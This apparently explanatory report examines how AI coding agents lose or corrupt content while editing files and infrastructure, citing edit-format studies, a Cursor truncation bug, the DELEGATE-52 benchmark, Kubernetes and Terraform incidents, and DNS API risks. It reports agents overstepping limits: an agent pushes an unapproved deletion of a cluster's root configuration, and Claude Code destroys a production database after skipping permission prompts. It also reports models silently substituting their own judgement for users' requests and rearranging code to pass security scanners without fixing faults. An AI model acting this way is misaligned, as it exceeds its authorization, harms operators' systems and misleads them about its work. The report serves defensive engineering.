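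Without training, models aren't necessarily good at choosing between a complete rewrite and a block-level diff. Given a description and one example, GPT-5 chose the cheaper option in 56.5% of cases, while a small model trained for the task did so in 91%. In *SWE-Edit*, letting a trained editor choose raised the share of tasks solved only from 69.4% to 69.9%, but reduced the cost by 12%.

Bölük found the largest differences, testing 16 models with three editing tools on 180 tasks, three times each. Each task asked a model to undo small bugs that Bölük had introduced into a file from React, a library for building web pages. The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with a format that Bölük designed. Familiarity with the format probably explains part of this, since OpenAI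 trains its models to use the patch tool in Codex (Willison, 2026).

In Bölük's format, the harness tags each line with a short hash of its content when the agent reads a file, so the `web` setting might appear as `4:a3|    copies: 3`. The agent then asks to replace line `4:a3`. The tag works as a version check for that single line. With two hexadecimal digits, as in Bölük's examples, a changed line would keep its old tag by chance about one time in 256.

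nwyin tested this format against exact replacement with three models and three programming languages, using 20 tasks per language. Exact replacement solved about 79% of the tasks and the tagged lines about 76%, with the largest drops in Python. nwyin cautions that the sample is small. Still, the result makes it doubtful that tagged lines are better in general, and for two of the three models exact replacement already worked most of the time.

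These experiments can help in choosing a reliable and cheap format, but none measured what happens to lines the model hasn't seen. Glukhov and Cheng and their colleagues put all the code in the prompt. Bölük compared the finished file with the original, so a dropped function would count as a failure, but the results don't separate such losses from other mistakes. The case for diff-based editing of infrastructure files rests mostly on how the method works, so it's important that the tool actually leaves the rest of the file alone.

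### A one-line edit deletes 149,334 lines

Cursor's tool did not. In *Agent StrReplace truncates files > 8 MiB (silent data loss)*, another thread on the Cursor forum, a user had the agent edit a scene file for the Unity game engine. Such a file is a text description of the objects in part of a game, and this one had 452,917 lines and took up about 12 MB. The agent had to rename `Main Camera` to `Main Camera_CURSOR_TEST`, which adds 12 bytes. Afterwards the file was this long:

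8,388,620 bytes = 8,388,608 + 12.

The first number on the right is exactly 8 MiB. The file now ended in the middle of a word, and Git counted 2 added lines and 149,334 deleted ones, although the tool had reported success. The additions were presumably the renamed line and the broken last line. When the user made the same change with `sed`, Git counted one line added and one deleted.

A Cursor employee confirmed the cause after a few minutes of testing. The tool read at most 8 MiB of the file, replaced the old text within that portion, and wrote the result back as the whole file without checking whether the read was complete.

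This documents, down to the byte, a truncated read followed by a complete replacement. The model needed only the line it was renaming, and it supplied a correct edit. The loss came from a later, incomplete read inside the editing tool. Neither a read-before-write rule nor a version check would have helped, because both concern what the agent has read.

The file was not infrastructure configuration, and no reconciler acted on it. A similar loss in infrastructure would need an unusually large file, since the limit is 58 times the size of the 3,000-line example, which is only 144 KB. Program-generated files, such as a full export of a system's settings, are more likely to reach it. The consequences would then depend on the format. Most programs would reject a JSON file that stops early because it would lack closing brackets. YAML doesn't require them, so a cut between two services can leave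 a valid but shorter file. A cut through `copies: 12` could also leave a valid `copies: 1`.

The user's version of Cursor, 3.12.30, dated from 21 July 2026. The employee recommended shell commands for large files until a fix was ready. Later the employee repeated the test on version 3.23.13 with a 14 MiB file of 400,000 lines. A single replacement lost 173,000 lines, and the tool again reported success. The bug was therefore still present many releases after Cursor knew the cause.

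Version 3.24 fixed this by making Cursor's edit tools refuse to change files larger than 8 MiB, which the agent now edits through the shell instead. This is much safer than silently cutting the file short, but shell edits also have risks. The command `sed -i 's/copies: 3/copies: 5/'` would change every service with three copies, and would also turn `copies: 30` into `copies: 50`. An exact string replacement tool would have rejected this edit because the text to replace appears more than once.

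An edit that the model and the user see as a diff can thus be a rewrite of the whole file. This is normal, because most file systems can't insert 12 bytes into the middle of a file. Editing programs usually write out a new copy instead, as `sed -i` does. According to OpenCode's revised tool description in *AT-AT*, each edit reads and rewrites the whole file. This is safe as long as the program has the complete file when it writes.

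A harness can check for this with simple arithmetic. For a single replacement, the sizes in bytes should satisfy

new file = old file − old text + new text.

The scene file should have grown by 12 bytes, but it shrank by more than 3 million. A tool that compared the expected and actual changes in size before saving would have caught the error, even if it had no information about the 8 MiB limit. It would need to allow for deliberate changes to line endings or text encoding, which also affect the size.

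### Reviewing a large diff

Anyone who saw Git's count of 149,334 deletions for a one-line change would have known at once that something was wrong. Cursor's less helpful review bar showed about 303,000 lines added and 452,000 deleted, as if the agent had replaced everything, and Cursor became unstable and crashed. The Makefile's missing lines were much easier to overlook because about 80 deletions don't stand out in a 62-file commit.

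Like the early version of Crush, Pi prepares a diff before editing. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, the Antigravity user erdem_inaga describes asking for a few new lines and getting a diff that removed large sections of a Python file. The user considered such diffs unsafe to accept. Google's staff asked for the version, model, prompt and diff. The cause is unknown, but the deletions were visible in the diff.

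Reviewers can make this easier by keeping infrastructure changes in separate commits and checking that the number of deleted lines fits the request, for example, one deleted line for a change to one number.

The user who reported the Makefile problem suggested a more specific check: Cursor would list the removed and added targets and ask for confirmation before replacing the file. The same check would work for services. For the faulty shop file, the list would contain only one removed name, `receipts`, even if the change were part of a very large commit. The list wouldn't show that `web` had lost its memory limit, though, so someone would still have to read the deleted lines.

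## DELEGATE-52, an experiment on content lost in long editing tasks

The Cursor bug deleted a third of a file because the editing tool had read only part of it. A model can also damage a document it has in full, and DELEGATE-52 measures how much damage accumulates over a long series of edits. Researchers at Microsoft tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional domains, such as accounting, music notation and Python programming. After 20 edits, three of the best models available at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The paper, "LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate", came out in April 2026 and caused enough discussion that the researchers published a reply, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*.

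The experiment demonstrates only the second of the accident's four steps, in which a worse version replaces a file. The models had access to every document in full, and no reconciler acted on the results.

### One task from start to score

DELEGATE-52 pairs every editing instruction with another that reverses it, so a model that carries out both perfectly ends up with the original document. This lets researchers score edits without writing out the right answers they would normally need, which would be very expensive for 2,125 tasks in 52 specialist formats.

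Take an accounting ledger with 100 entries (the numbers in this example are invented).

1. The model receives the ledger, some irrelevant files and an instruction to split the ledger into one file per expense category, keeping a record of the original order.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives the split files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in the original order.
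3. A program that can parse ledgers compares the result with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as extra spaces. If 95 entries come back and three of those have the wrong amount, the score is 92%. The missing entries account for five points of the loss and the wrong amounts for three.

The next round trip starts from the damaged ledger and uses a different task, such as sorting the entries by date and then restoring their order. A full chain has ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and nobody repairs the document between them. The documents are real, mostly from GitHub, and each have 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The irrelevant files add 8,000 to 12,000 tokens.

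A low score doesn't show whether the model went wrong while making the edit or while reversing it. A model might also carry out only the easy part of an instruction, which makes the change easier to reverse. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and it labeled 16.7% of them as attempts at only part of the instruction. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

### Why the average is a poor guide to a single edit

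If every interaction lost the same share of the remaining content, a loss of 1.4% each time would be enough to produce the headline result:

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75.

On the 3,000-line example file, that would be about 42 lines per edit, but the actual losses were much less even. The researchers called a round trip a critical failure if the score dropped by at least 10 points, and these failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure on the first round trip in 13.7% of its chains, and at least one by the tenth round trip in 49.7%.

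Critical failures cost Opus an average of 26.6 points per chain. Since only about half of the chains had one, the affected chains must have lost about

26.6 ÷ 0.497 ≈ 54 points.

The smaller losses totaled 4.3 points per chain. These figures add up every drop and ignore later recoveries, so they somewhat overstate the final loss. Most edits do little or no damage, and a few destroy a large part of the document. An engineer who finds nothing wrong in an agent's first five edits has therefore learned little about the sixth. But if someone reads the diff, a sudden loss of 300 lines is easier to notice than a loss of 42.

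Better models had critical failures later and less often. By the end, 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains had failed critically at least once, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5.4 and 96.4% for the much older GPT-4o.

The models also differed in whether they deleted content or altered it. The researchers measured the two separately in 38 domains where they could count elements such as ledger entries. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which mostly kept the content but corrupted it. The true share of deletions is probably higher, because the method compares only totals and misses a deleted entry if the model also invents one. In a separate classification of individual failures, deletions made up 28% for Opus and 43% for GPT-4o.

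The Cursor user suggested listing the removed names, but that list would miss altered values, such as a memory limit changed from 512 MB to 256 MB.

### What made the losses larger

The researchers tested four OpenAI models under several conditions. The table gives the average score, which is roughly the share of content still intact.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, without irrelevant files | After 20, with file tools |
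|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 77.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% |

Irrelevant files did more harm as the number of interactions grew. Removing them improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. This could matter for infrastructure, where a folder often holds near-identical files for testing and production.

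More surprisingly, models that could read, write and delete files and run Python scripts did worse than models that returned the new document directly, even though the tools let them skip irrelevant files. However, the harness had no tool for diff-based edits. Its write tool replaced whole files, and GPT-5.4 split its work about evenly between that tool and scripts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that edit by exact replacement. The harness also cut off script output at 10,000 characters, so a model that printed a long document from a script instead of using the read tool could have seen only part of it.

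Longer documents lost more of their content. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 in five domains, documents of about 1,000 tokens kept 97.3% of their content after two interactions and 91.4% after 20. Documents of about 10,000 tokens kept 90.1% and 59.9%. The researchers estimate that each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 3.6 points over a full chain. At that rate the 36,000-token example file would finish below zero, so the decline can't stay linear, and the experiment gives no reliable figure for a file that long.

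Longer chains also caused more damage, though the loss slowed. GPT-5.4 had kept 58.7% of the content after 100 interactions. The variety of tasks seems to matter more than the number of edits. When GPT-5.4 repeated the same task for a whole chain, it kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. An agent that only updates a version number every week may therefore be at less risk than one that gets a different job each time.

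### How far this carries over to infrastructure

Microsoft reports that Python code lost less than 1% of its content on average over 20 interactions, compared with 19% to 34% across all domains for strong models. The researchers also found that models did relatively well on database schemas. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, the code and configuration category averaged 95.6%, compared with 89.9% for everyday documents such as recipes. Models generally preserved repetitive text with many symbols and numbers better than prose, and most configuration files fit that description.

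The tasks were also unlike most infrastructure work. Models had the most trouble with instructions that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, and less with local changes. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates the risk of a very local change, such as raising `web` from three copies to five. However, the score measures how much content is wrong, not how much harm the errors do. One wrong number in 500 barely affects the score, but in a firewall rule it could cut off a service.

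Real teams also have defences that the experiment left out, such as version control. In its reply, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness. It argues that production systems can limit the damage with verification loops, in which software checks the result and the model corrects it. This is plausible, but the reply includes no figures for such systems.

The results are probably out of date for the best current models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released stronger models since then.

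Research on newer models has looked at related problems instead. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted bugs into solutions to 400 programming problems and found that even GPT-5.5 often rewrote more code than the repair needed. Telling models to preserve the original code reduced the average excess change by about a third, and slightly more of the repairs worked.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) used 145 prompts to test whether models change a business user's request without telling them. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When challenged, the Claude models admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgement. This failure differs from losing track of a long document, and better recall wouldn't fix it, but the result is similar for a user who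 doesn't read the output.

### Experiments on existing infrastructure files

Few experiments on infrastructure measure changes that nobody requested. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) asked models to extend existing code for Amazon's cloud in 100 tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34%. But an answer counted as correct if it passed tests of the requested feature, even if it also removed something the tests didn't cover.

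Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, came closer by asking three models to repair security faults in 70 configuration files. The files were for Terraform, which creates cloud resources from configuration, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines. A security scanner then checked whether the fault was gone and whether new ones had appeared. With a plain request, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 introduced no new faults, while the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of the Terraform files and 45% of the Kubernetes files. The number of lines changed in a typical Terraform repair equaled 48% of the original's lines for Maverick, compared with 16% to 23% for the Claude models. The files were small, so a few changed lines made up a large share.

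One of Sonnet's repairs was supposed to encrypt a server's disk, but it left the disk unencrypted and switched off the server's public internet address, which nobody had asked for. The scanner detected that the original fault was still there, and Sonnet fixed it on the second attempt. Across the Terraform files, feedback of this kind raised the share of successful repairs from 32–50% to 68–92%, depending on the model and prompt. This supports Microsoft's argument for verification loops. But a scanner that looks for faults has a serious limitation here, because it finds none in a database that has been deleted. In a file with several resources, a model could probably pass all of Chauhan's checks by removing the faulty one.

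Terraform's own checks can be misleading as well. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) told three older models to fix one security fault per file and leave unrelated resources alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the scanner's warning in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of its repairs produced a valid plan (Terraform's preview of what it would create, change or destroy). Many of the real-world files, however, could not produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair. Of the 14 real-world repairs whose plans could be compared with the originals, ten removed the warning but left the underlying weakness in place. In one recurring example, the model rearranged an access policy so that it no longer triggered the warning but still granted access to every resource.

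*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The experiment gave models complete Kubernetes files and asked them to change one value and nothing else. A program then compared every field with the original. Each of the 83 tasks was run five times, and the table gives the share of runs in which the model made only the requested change.

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
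|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Unified diff, with strict matching | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Unified diff, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| A program replaces the named value | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 was right in 405 of 415 rewrites. In the other ten it dropped a field or changed a neighbouring one, though the same request succeeded in at least one other run each time. Four of the ten failures were in the two tasks that changed a program's number of copies, the same kind of request as in the shop example. All ten came from six tasks, so the failures weren't independent. If they had been, an error rate of 10 in 415 would mean that about 39% of chains of 20 rewrites contained at least one error. About 80 of the 83 tasks used the same file, so the rates may not hold for other files.

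Most of the unified diffs failed because their line numbers were wrong. GNU patch, a standard tool that tolerates imperfect matches, applied 96% of Sonnet's diffs, but about one in seven were applied in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring value without an error message. A stricter tool that ignored line numbers but required a unique match applied 67.5% and misplaced none. This is good evidence for the earlier worry about near matches in repetitive configuration.

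In Davineni's preferred method, the model specifies only the resource, the field and the new value. An ordinary program then finds the old value in the text and replaces it, or rejects the edit if the target is missing or ambiguous. The perfect score follows largely from this design, because every method received the correct change in advance. The program had one known flaw with YAML aliases, which let one entry reuse a value from another. It edited the shared value instead of rejecting the edit.

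An early run of the experiment also produced a truncated write. Davineni had limited the models' output to 4,000 tokens, but the main file had about 9,300. Sonnet read the whole file and began to reproduce it, but the limit cut off the new version after roughly 43%. Sonnet's success rate appeared to be 2.4% until Davineni raised the limit. If a harness had saved the truncated output over the original, more than half of the file would have been lost, even though Sonnet had read all of it.

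## A deleted Kubernetes root configuration and systems that remove whatever is left out

In these experiments, a dropped field only caused a test to fail, because nobody ran the files. On Monday 29 June 2026, an AI agent removed one block of YAML from the configuration of a live Kubernetes cluster, and a company's production systems went down within minutes. The only source for this incident is Blended Labs' *How I took down prod*, written by the engineer who was working with the agent.

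### A duplicate that wasn't one

The engineer had spent about an hour fixing problems with the agent, which would investigate, suggest a fix and get the go-ahead. They were now trying to find out why one service kept failing to deploy. The agent found two YAML blocks in different files that had the same name and seemed to do the same job. It said it would remove one, then committed and pushed the change before the engineer could press Escape to stop it.

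The deleted block was `flux-system`, the root configuration, which told the cluster where to find the settings for production, staging, monitoring and everything else. Nobody had requested or approved its removal. The agent evidently had permission to push to the branch that controlled the cluster, so it did not have to wait for an answer. The engineer wrote "wait, don't delete that", but it was too late. As in the Makefile case, the same commit also made an unrelated change, adding a timeout to another component.

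The agent must have read at least part of both files to compare the blocks. Blended Labs doesn't say how much it read, and the transcript at the end of the post is a joke. The mistake can be explained without a truncated read. Judging from the result, the agent seems to have had the relevant text but misunderstood what one block did in the running system. In that case, it lacked knowledge of the system rather than part of the file.

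A shared name is weak evidence of duplication. Kubernetes allows two objects to have the same name if they belong to different API groups. Flux, the reconciler in this case, has its own object called a Kustomization, which is easy to confuse with `kustomization.yaml`, a file for a separate tool called Kustomize. The outcome also suggests that the two blocks weren't interchangeable. If both had declared the same object and Flux had used both, removing one would have left the other, and Flux would have had no reason to delete anything.

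The file-level safeguards would probably not have helped, because the agent's deletion of the block was deliberate. The engineer admits making the same mistake before without an agent, so the mistake isn't unique to AI, though an agent can make and push such a change quickly.

### How a missing block becomes a deletion

The company used GitOps, in which a Git repository holds the declared state and a reconciler keeps the cluster matching it. Flux's documentation page *Kustomization* describes this process and the object that performs most of it.

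1. An object called a GitRepository checks the repository at a set interval and makes the latest version available inside the cluster.
2. A Kustomization points to a folder in that version. Flux builds a list of objects from the files there, validates them and applies them to the cluster.
3. Flux records the objects it has applied in an inventory.
4. When a new commit arrives, Flux builds the list again. If pruning is on, it deletes every object that is in the inventory but missing from the new list.

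The shop in the earlier example would lose `receipts` this way. A service that someone created by hand would survive, because it was never in the inventory. Blended Labs' summary, that Flux deletes anything that isn't in Git, is therefore slightly too broad.

Pruning has no default, so whoever writes a Kustomization has to set it to true or false. Flux's recommended production settings turn it on, which is useful because a retired service would otherwise keep running until someone removed it.

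The root configuration was a much worse thing to lose than one service. When a Kustomization itself disappears, Flux by default also deletes everything that it had applied, provided pruning is on. A root Kustomization typically applies other Kustomizations, each with its own inventory. If it had 12 of them and each managed ten objects, a single missing block could lead to

1 + 12 + 120 = 133 deletions.

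These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer could misjudge the damage from the number of deleted lines in a diff. Here, the reviewer would have seen only a short block removed.

The engineer also had very little time to object. In Flux's recommended production settings, Flux checks the GitRepository for new commits every minute, so it finds a bad commit after 30 seconds on average. The Kustomization's 60-minute interval doesn't add a delay, because Flux handles a new commit as soon as it fetches it. An engineer can stop Flux from applying new commits by suspending the Kustomization, but would have to do so within that minute.

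It is unclear how much Flux deleted. Blended Labs writes that the cluster "deleted everything", but also that the missing services were "not crashed, not broken, but frozen". One possible explanation is that Flux removed part of itself before it had finished. Kubernetes deletes some objects in two phases, first marking them and then waiting for other software to clean up. If that software is gone, the objects stay marked and the programs they manage may keep running. Blended Labs says production was lost, so users presumably noticed, but it doesn't describe what they saw.

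### What a revert can bring back

Recovery took about 11 minutes from detection and needed three commands. The engineer reverted the bad commit and pushed the result, applied the restored configuration to the cluster, and waited 90 seconds.

The bad commit was made at 12:15, and the commit that restored the block was made at 12:19. If recovery took 11 minutes, production can't have been fully back before about 12:26, so restoring the file was apparently not enough. A reply in *Delete behaviour*, a discussion among Flux users, explains why. When a Kustomization created by another one is deleted, Flux re-creates it at the next reconciliation, but a root Kustomization has no parent to re-create it, so someone had to apply the root by hand.

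After that, the same process that had spread the damage repaired it, because the files listed everything the cluster should contain and Flux created whatever was missing. Git's history also showed which commit had caused the damage. Blended Labs estimates that recovery would have taken hours without GitOps, which is plausible. But without a reconciler that applied every commit, removing a block from a file would have had no effect until someone deployed the change.

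However, Git can only restore what is in Git. A Kubernetes configuration might contain a PersistentVolumeClaim, which is a program's request for disk space. If Flux prunes the claim, the storage system may delete the disk, depending on how the team has set it up. Reverting the commit would then restore the claim, but the new disk would be empty. The team would have to recover any lost data, such as a database of customer orders, from a backup.

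Namespaces, which group objects within a cluster, are another risk. When a namespace is deleted, Kubernetes also deletes the objects inside it, including any that someone created by hand and never stored in Git. Blended Labs mentions no lost data, but its 11-minute recovery is little evidence of how a similar mistake would affect a company with its databases in the cluster.

### A DNS call that loses seven records

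The same rule can apply without a file or a reconciler. The domain name system (DNS) holds the records that direct visitors to a website and email to a mail server. The domain seller Namecheap lets programs change these records through the `setHosts` call. Its *API Documentation* warns that the call deletes any host records it doesn't include.

Suppose the shop's domain has these eight records, where `@` stands for the domain itself.

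| Name | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `@` | A | Address of the website |
| `www` | CNAME | Directs `www` to the same website |
| `api` | A | Address of the server behind the shop's app |
| `@` | MX | Main mail server |
| `@` | MX | Backup mail server |
| `@` | TXT | Servers that may send the shop's email |
| `key1._domainkey` | TXT | Key for checking signatures on that email |
| `@` | CAA | Authority that may issue the site's certificates |

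An engineer moving the app to a new server asks an agent to change the `api` address. The agent sends one new record with the right name and address. Namecheap replaces all eight existing records with that one, so the other seven are lost. The app works, but the website has no address and incoming email can't be delivered. If the agent had been adding a ninth name instead, Namecheap would have deleted all eight old records.

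Namecheap's example response contains the domain name and a success flag but doesn't list deleted records. The failure may also take time to appear, because other computers can keep a copy of each record for a period called its time to live. Namecheap's default is 1,800 seconds (half an hour), and the maximum is 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). An engineer who opened the website right after the change could still see it working. The missing CAA record might go unnoticed for months, since it only restricts who can issue certificates.

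Recovery could also be harder than in the Kubernetes case. Unless the team had saved the old records, someone would have to reconstruct them.

Glama's *set_dns_hosts*, a page in a directory of tools for AI agents, describes a tool built around this call. The description warns the agent that Namecheap deletes omitted records, and tells it to fetch the current set, merge its changes and send everything. *namecheap api*, a set of instructions for coding agents, contains a similar warning. This is good advice, but it only helps if the agent follows it. The tool also switches the domain to Namecheap's DNS service if the domain was using another one. In that case, the records stored at Namecheap might not match those in use, so an agent that followed the advice could still leave some out.

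No agent is known to have caused a DNS outage in this way. The closest case is a bug in an ordinary program. amiller (2025), in *fix(namecheap): Fix XML namespace and DNSRecord type conversion*, explains that a script looked for a label beginning with `https://` in Namecheap's replies, but the actual label began with `http://`. The script therefore never found any existing records. Each time it added a record, it sent only that one, and Namecheap deleted the rest.

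Here an incomplete read was followed by a complete replacement, and the live system changed at once. The fix doesn't mention an outage, but it describes a second bug that passed existing records on in the wrong format. If the script had found any records, it would probably have ended in an error instead of deleting them. A program that does the merging can spare an agent from remembering every record, but it should stop if it finds no existing records, because the read may have failed.

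Other companies' calls are safer. Glama's *DNS_updateDNSRecordsV1* describes a tool for the web host Hostinger whose overwrite option replaces only records with the same name and type. The agent's `api` record would replace the old one and leave the other seven alone. But the two mail server records share a name and type, so an agent that sent only a new main server with overwrite on would still delete the backup server's record.

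*How Can I Stop My AI Agent from Making Unintended Changes*, from the domain company 101domain, recommends having a person confirm important changes. Its sample instruction tells the agent to confirm the exact domain and destination before it changes web forwarding. A similar confirmation here would show the engineer the correct domain and new address, but the engineer could catch the error only if it also listed the seven records about to be deleted. The company also advises limiting the agent's permissions to what it needs, which reduces the number of domains at risk.

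### Partial updates

HTTP, the protocol that web programs use to communicate, has a PUT method for replacing a resource and a PATCH method for sending only the changes to it. *PUT* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines the PUT method as a request to create a resource or replace its state with the content of the message. Anything missing from the message is therefore missing from the new version.

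Some servers also accept a PUT that covers only part of a document, but *rfc9110*, the full HTTP standard, warns that others may save the fragment as the complete new version. A client that needs to make a partial change should use PATCH if the server supports it.

Kubernetes accepts several kinds of PATCH. With one called JSON Patch, an agent could raise `web` from three copies to five like this:

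```
[
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/spec/replicas", "value": 3},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/spec/replicas", "value": 5}
]
```

The first line makes the patch fail if `web` no longer has three copies. This is similar to exact string replacement in a file, except that the agent sends the patch to one named object, so it can't match an identical line under `payments`. The agent can still delete a field, but only by naming it.

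### Version checks

The HTTP header If-Match, which Nielsen and LaLiberte recommended in 1999, addresses a different problem, the lost update. The Kubernetes equivalent is the `resourceVersion` that every object has. A client sends it back with a PUT, and the server refuses the write with a 409 Conflict error if the object has changed in the meantime.

As with files, a matching version doesn't mean that the client has seen everything. In Kubernetes, the version is in the metadata, which normally comes before the main settings, so an agent with a truncated view could have a valid version number but only some of the settings. The Kubernetes documentation also warns about ordinary programs that read an object, drop the fields they don't recognise and send the rest back in a PUT request. The server accepts the update because the version matches, and those fields are lost.

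Git similarly rejects a push to a branch that has changed since the writer last copied it. In the Blended Labs case the push went through, presumably because the agent's copy was up to date.

*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes making version checks compulsory for resources that both people and automated programs edit. A server would reject a write, returning error 428 if it had no version and error 412 if its version was old. After a 412, the client would have to check the current state and reconcile its change with it before trying again. This rule is useful for agents, which might otherwise resend the same content with the new version attached.

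The proposal also covers servers that accept a change and apply it later, requiring them to keep the version protected or check it when the change takes effect. That would fix the gap between check and write in Crush's early write tool. Jurkovikj's text is an individual draft, not a standard, and it does not solve the problem of omissions.

### Fields with owners

Kubernetes has another way to update objects, which offers some protection against both problems. *Server-Side Apply* describes how the server records which person or program, called a field manager, set each field. A manager sends only the fields it needs to set, and the server combines them with the existing object. If the manager tries to change a field that another manager owns, the server reports a conflict unless the manager forces the change.

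What happens to an omitted field depends on who owns it. The server leaves it alone if another manager owns it. If the sender was its only owner, the server deletes the field or resets it to its default. An agent that sends partial updates can be caught out by this:

1. Engineers have set `web` to three copies. The agent, under its own manager name, applies a file that contains only the new number, five. The server reports a conflict, so the agent forces the change and becomes the field's only owner.
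2. A week later, the agent applies a file that contains only a new memory limit. The number of copies is missing from this file and has no other owner, so the server resets it to the default, which is one.

The shop now has a fifth of the capacity it needs, even though the second request didn't mention the number of copies. To avoid this, the agent has to include every field it owns each time it applies a file.

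The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, uses the manager name `kubectl` unless someone chooses another. If the agent and the engineers all use this default, the server treats them as one manager, and the agent can delete an engineer's optional setting by leaving it out. Required fields are safer because Kubernetes rejects an object that lacks them.

By default, Kubernetes treats each list in a custom resource (a type of object that someone has added to the cluster) as a single field. If a custom firewall object had a list of 20 rules and its owner applied a file with only one, the other 19 would be deleted. An ordinary PUT request bypasses the protection because it never fails on an ownership conflict.

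| Remedy | Does it stop a stale copy from undoing someone's change? | Does it stop an omission from deleting something? |
|---|---|---|
| If-Match or `resourceVersion` | Yes | No |
| PATCH that names one field | Yes for other fields, but for that field only with a condition or version check | Yes |
| Server-side apply | For fields that others own, unless the agent forces the change | Only for fields that others own |
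| Pruning disabled for an object | No | It keeps the object, but not every setting in it |

Kubernetes can also test a change without saving it, which is called a dry run. It returns the object as it would look after the change, so a program could compare it with the current one and list any missing fields. But a dry run requires the same permission as the real change, so a team can't give an agent permission for dry runs only.

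### Protecting the root

None of the first three remedies would have saved the Blended Labs cluster, because the agent's copy appears to have been current and Flux correctly applied what the repository declared. Protection from pruning might have saved it. Flux doesn't prune objects with the annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/prune: disabled`, so the root could have stayed in the cluster after its text disappeared from Git. The Flux project suggests this annotation for namespaces and storage, where an accidental deletion is hardest to undo.

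A second setting, `deletionPolicy: Orphan`, applies when a Kustomization is deleted. Flux then leaves everything the Kustomization had applied in place, and the services keep running unmanaged until someone restores the Kustomization. With either setting, engineers have to delete retired objects themselves. That seems acceptable for a root configuration or a database disk, which teams rarely retire, but it would be tedious for every service.

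A team can also limit what Flux can delete. By default, a Kustomization runs with cluster administrator rights. It can instead run under a restricted account, such as one with access to only a single namespace, so that a mistake in one application's files can't remove another application. The root configuration needs broader rights, so it is harder to protect this way.

The simplest measure is probably to stop the agent from pushing to the branch that Flux reads. In Flux's examples, each GitRepository follows one named branch. If the agent had been able to push only to a different branch, its commit would have stayed there until a person merged it, and the engineer's objection would have come in time.

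## The DataTalks.Club deletion and estimating what a Terraform change will destroy

Terraform's counterpart to the Flux inventory is its state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real cloud resource. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free data courses, after the state file had been missing and then reappeared at the wrong moment. The agent had an incomplete view of the system, but nothing suggests that it had read only part of a configuration file.

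### From duplicates to a deleted database

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, and later gave more detail in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He wanted to move a second project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which already hosted the course platform. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform project for the new site, but Grigorev added the site to the existing project so that it could share a private network with the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

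He had also just changed computers. The state file was still on the old one, although he thought it was in shared storage.

1. At about 10 pm, Claude Code ran Terraform on the new computer. Without a state file, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources. Grigorev had expected five or six, but the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts and was already applying the plan. He stopped it partway.
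2. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. The agent began removing them with AWS's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive, so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one that described production. Grigorev didn't notice.
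4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it run.

The command removed the network, the servers, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automated snapshots. Grigorev soon saw that the site was down, but the deletion had already finished.

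He upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but with an empty state file, Terraform couldn't have deleted the existing database. The deletion also required the restored file, the destroy command and a Terraform project that covered everything. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* describes the restored file as outdated, which is also a little misleading, because the file was older than the one it replaced but still accurate enough for Terraform to find and destroy the production systems.

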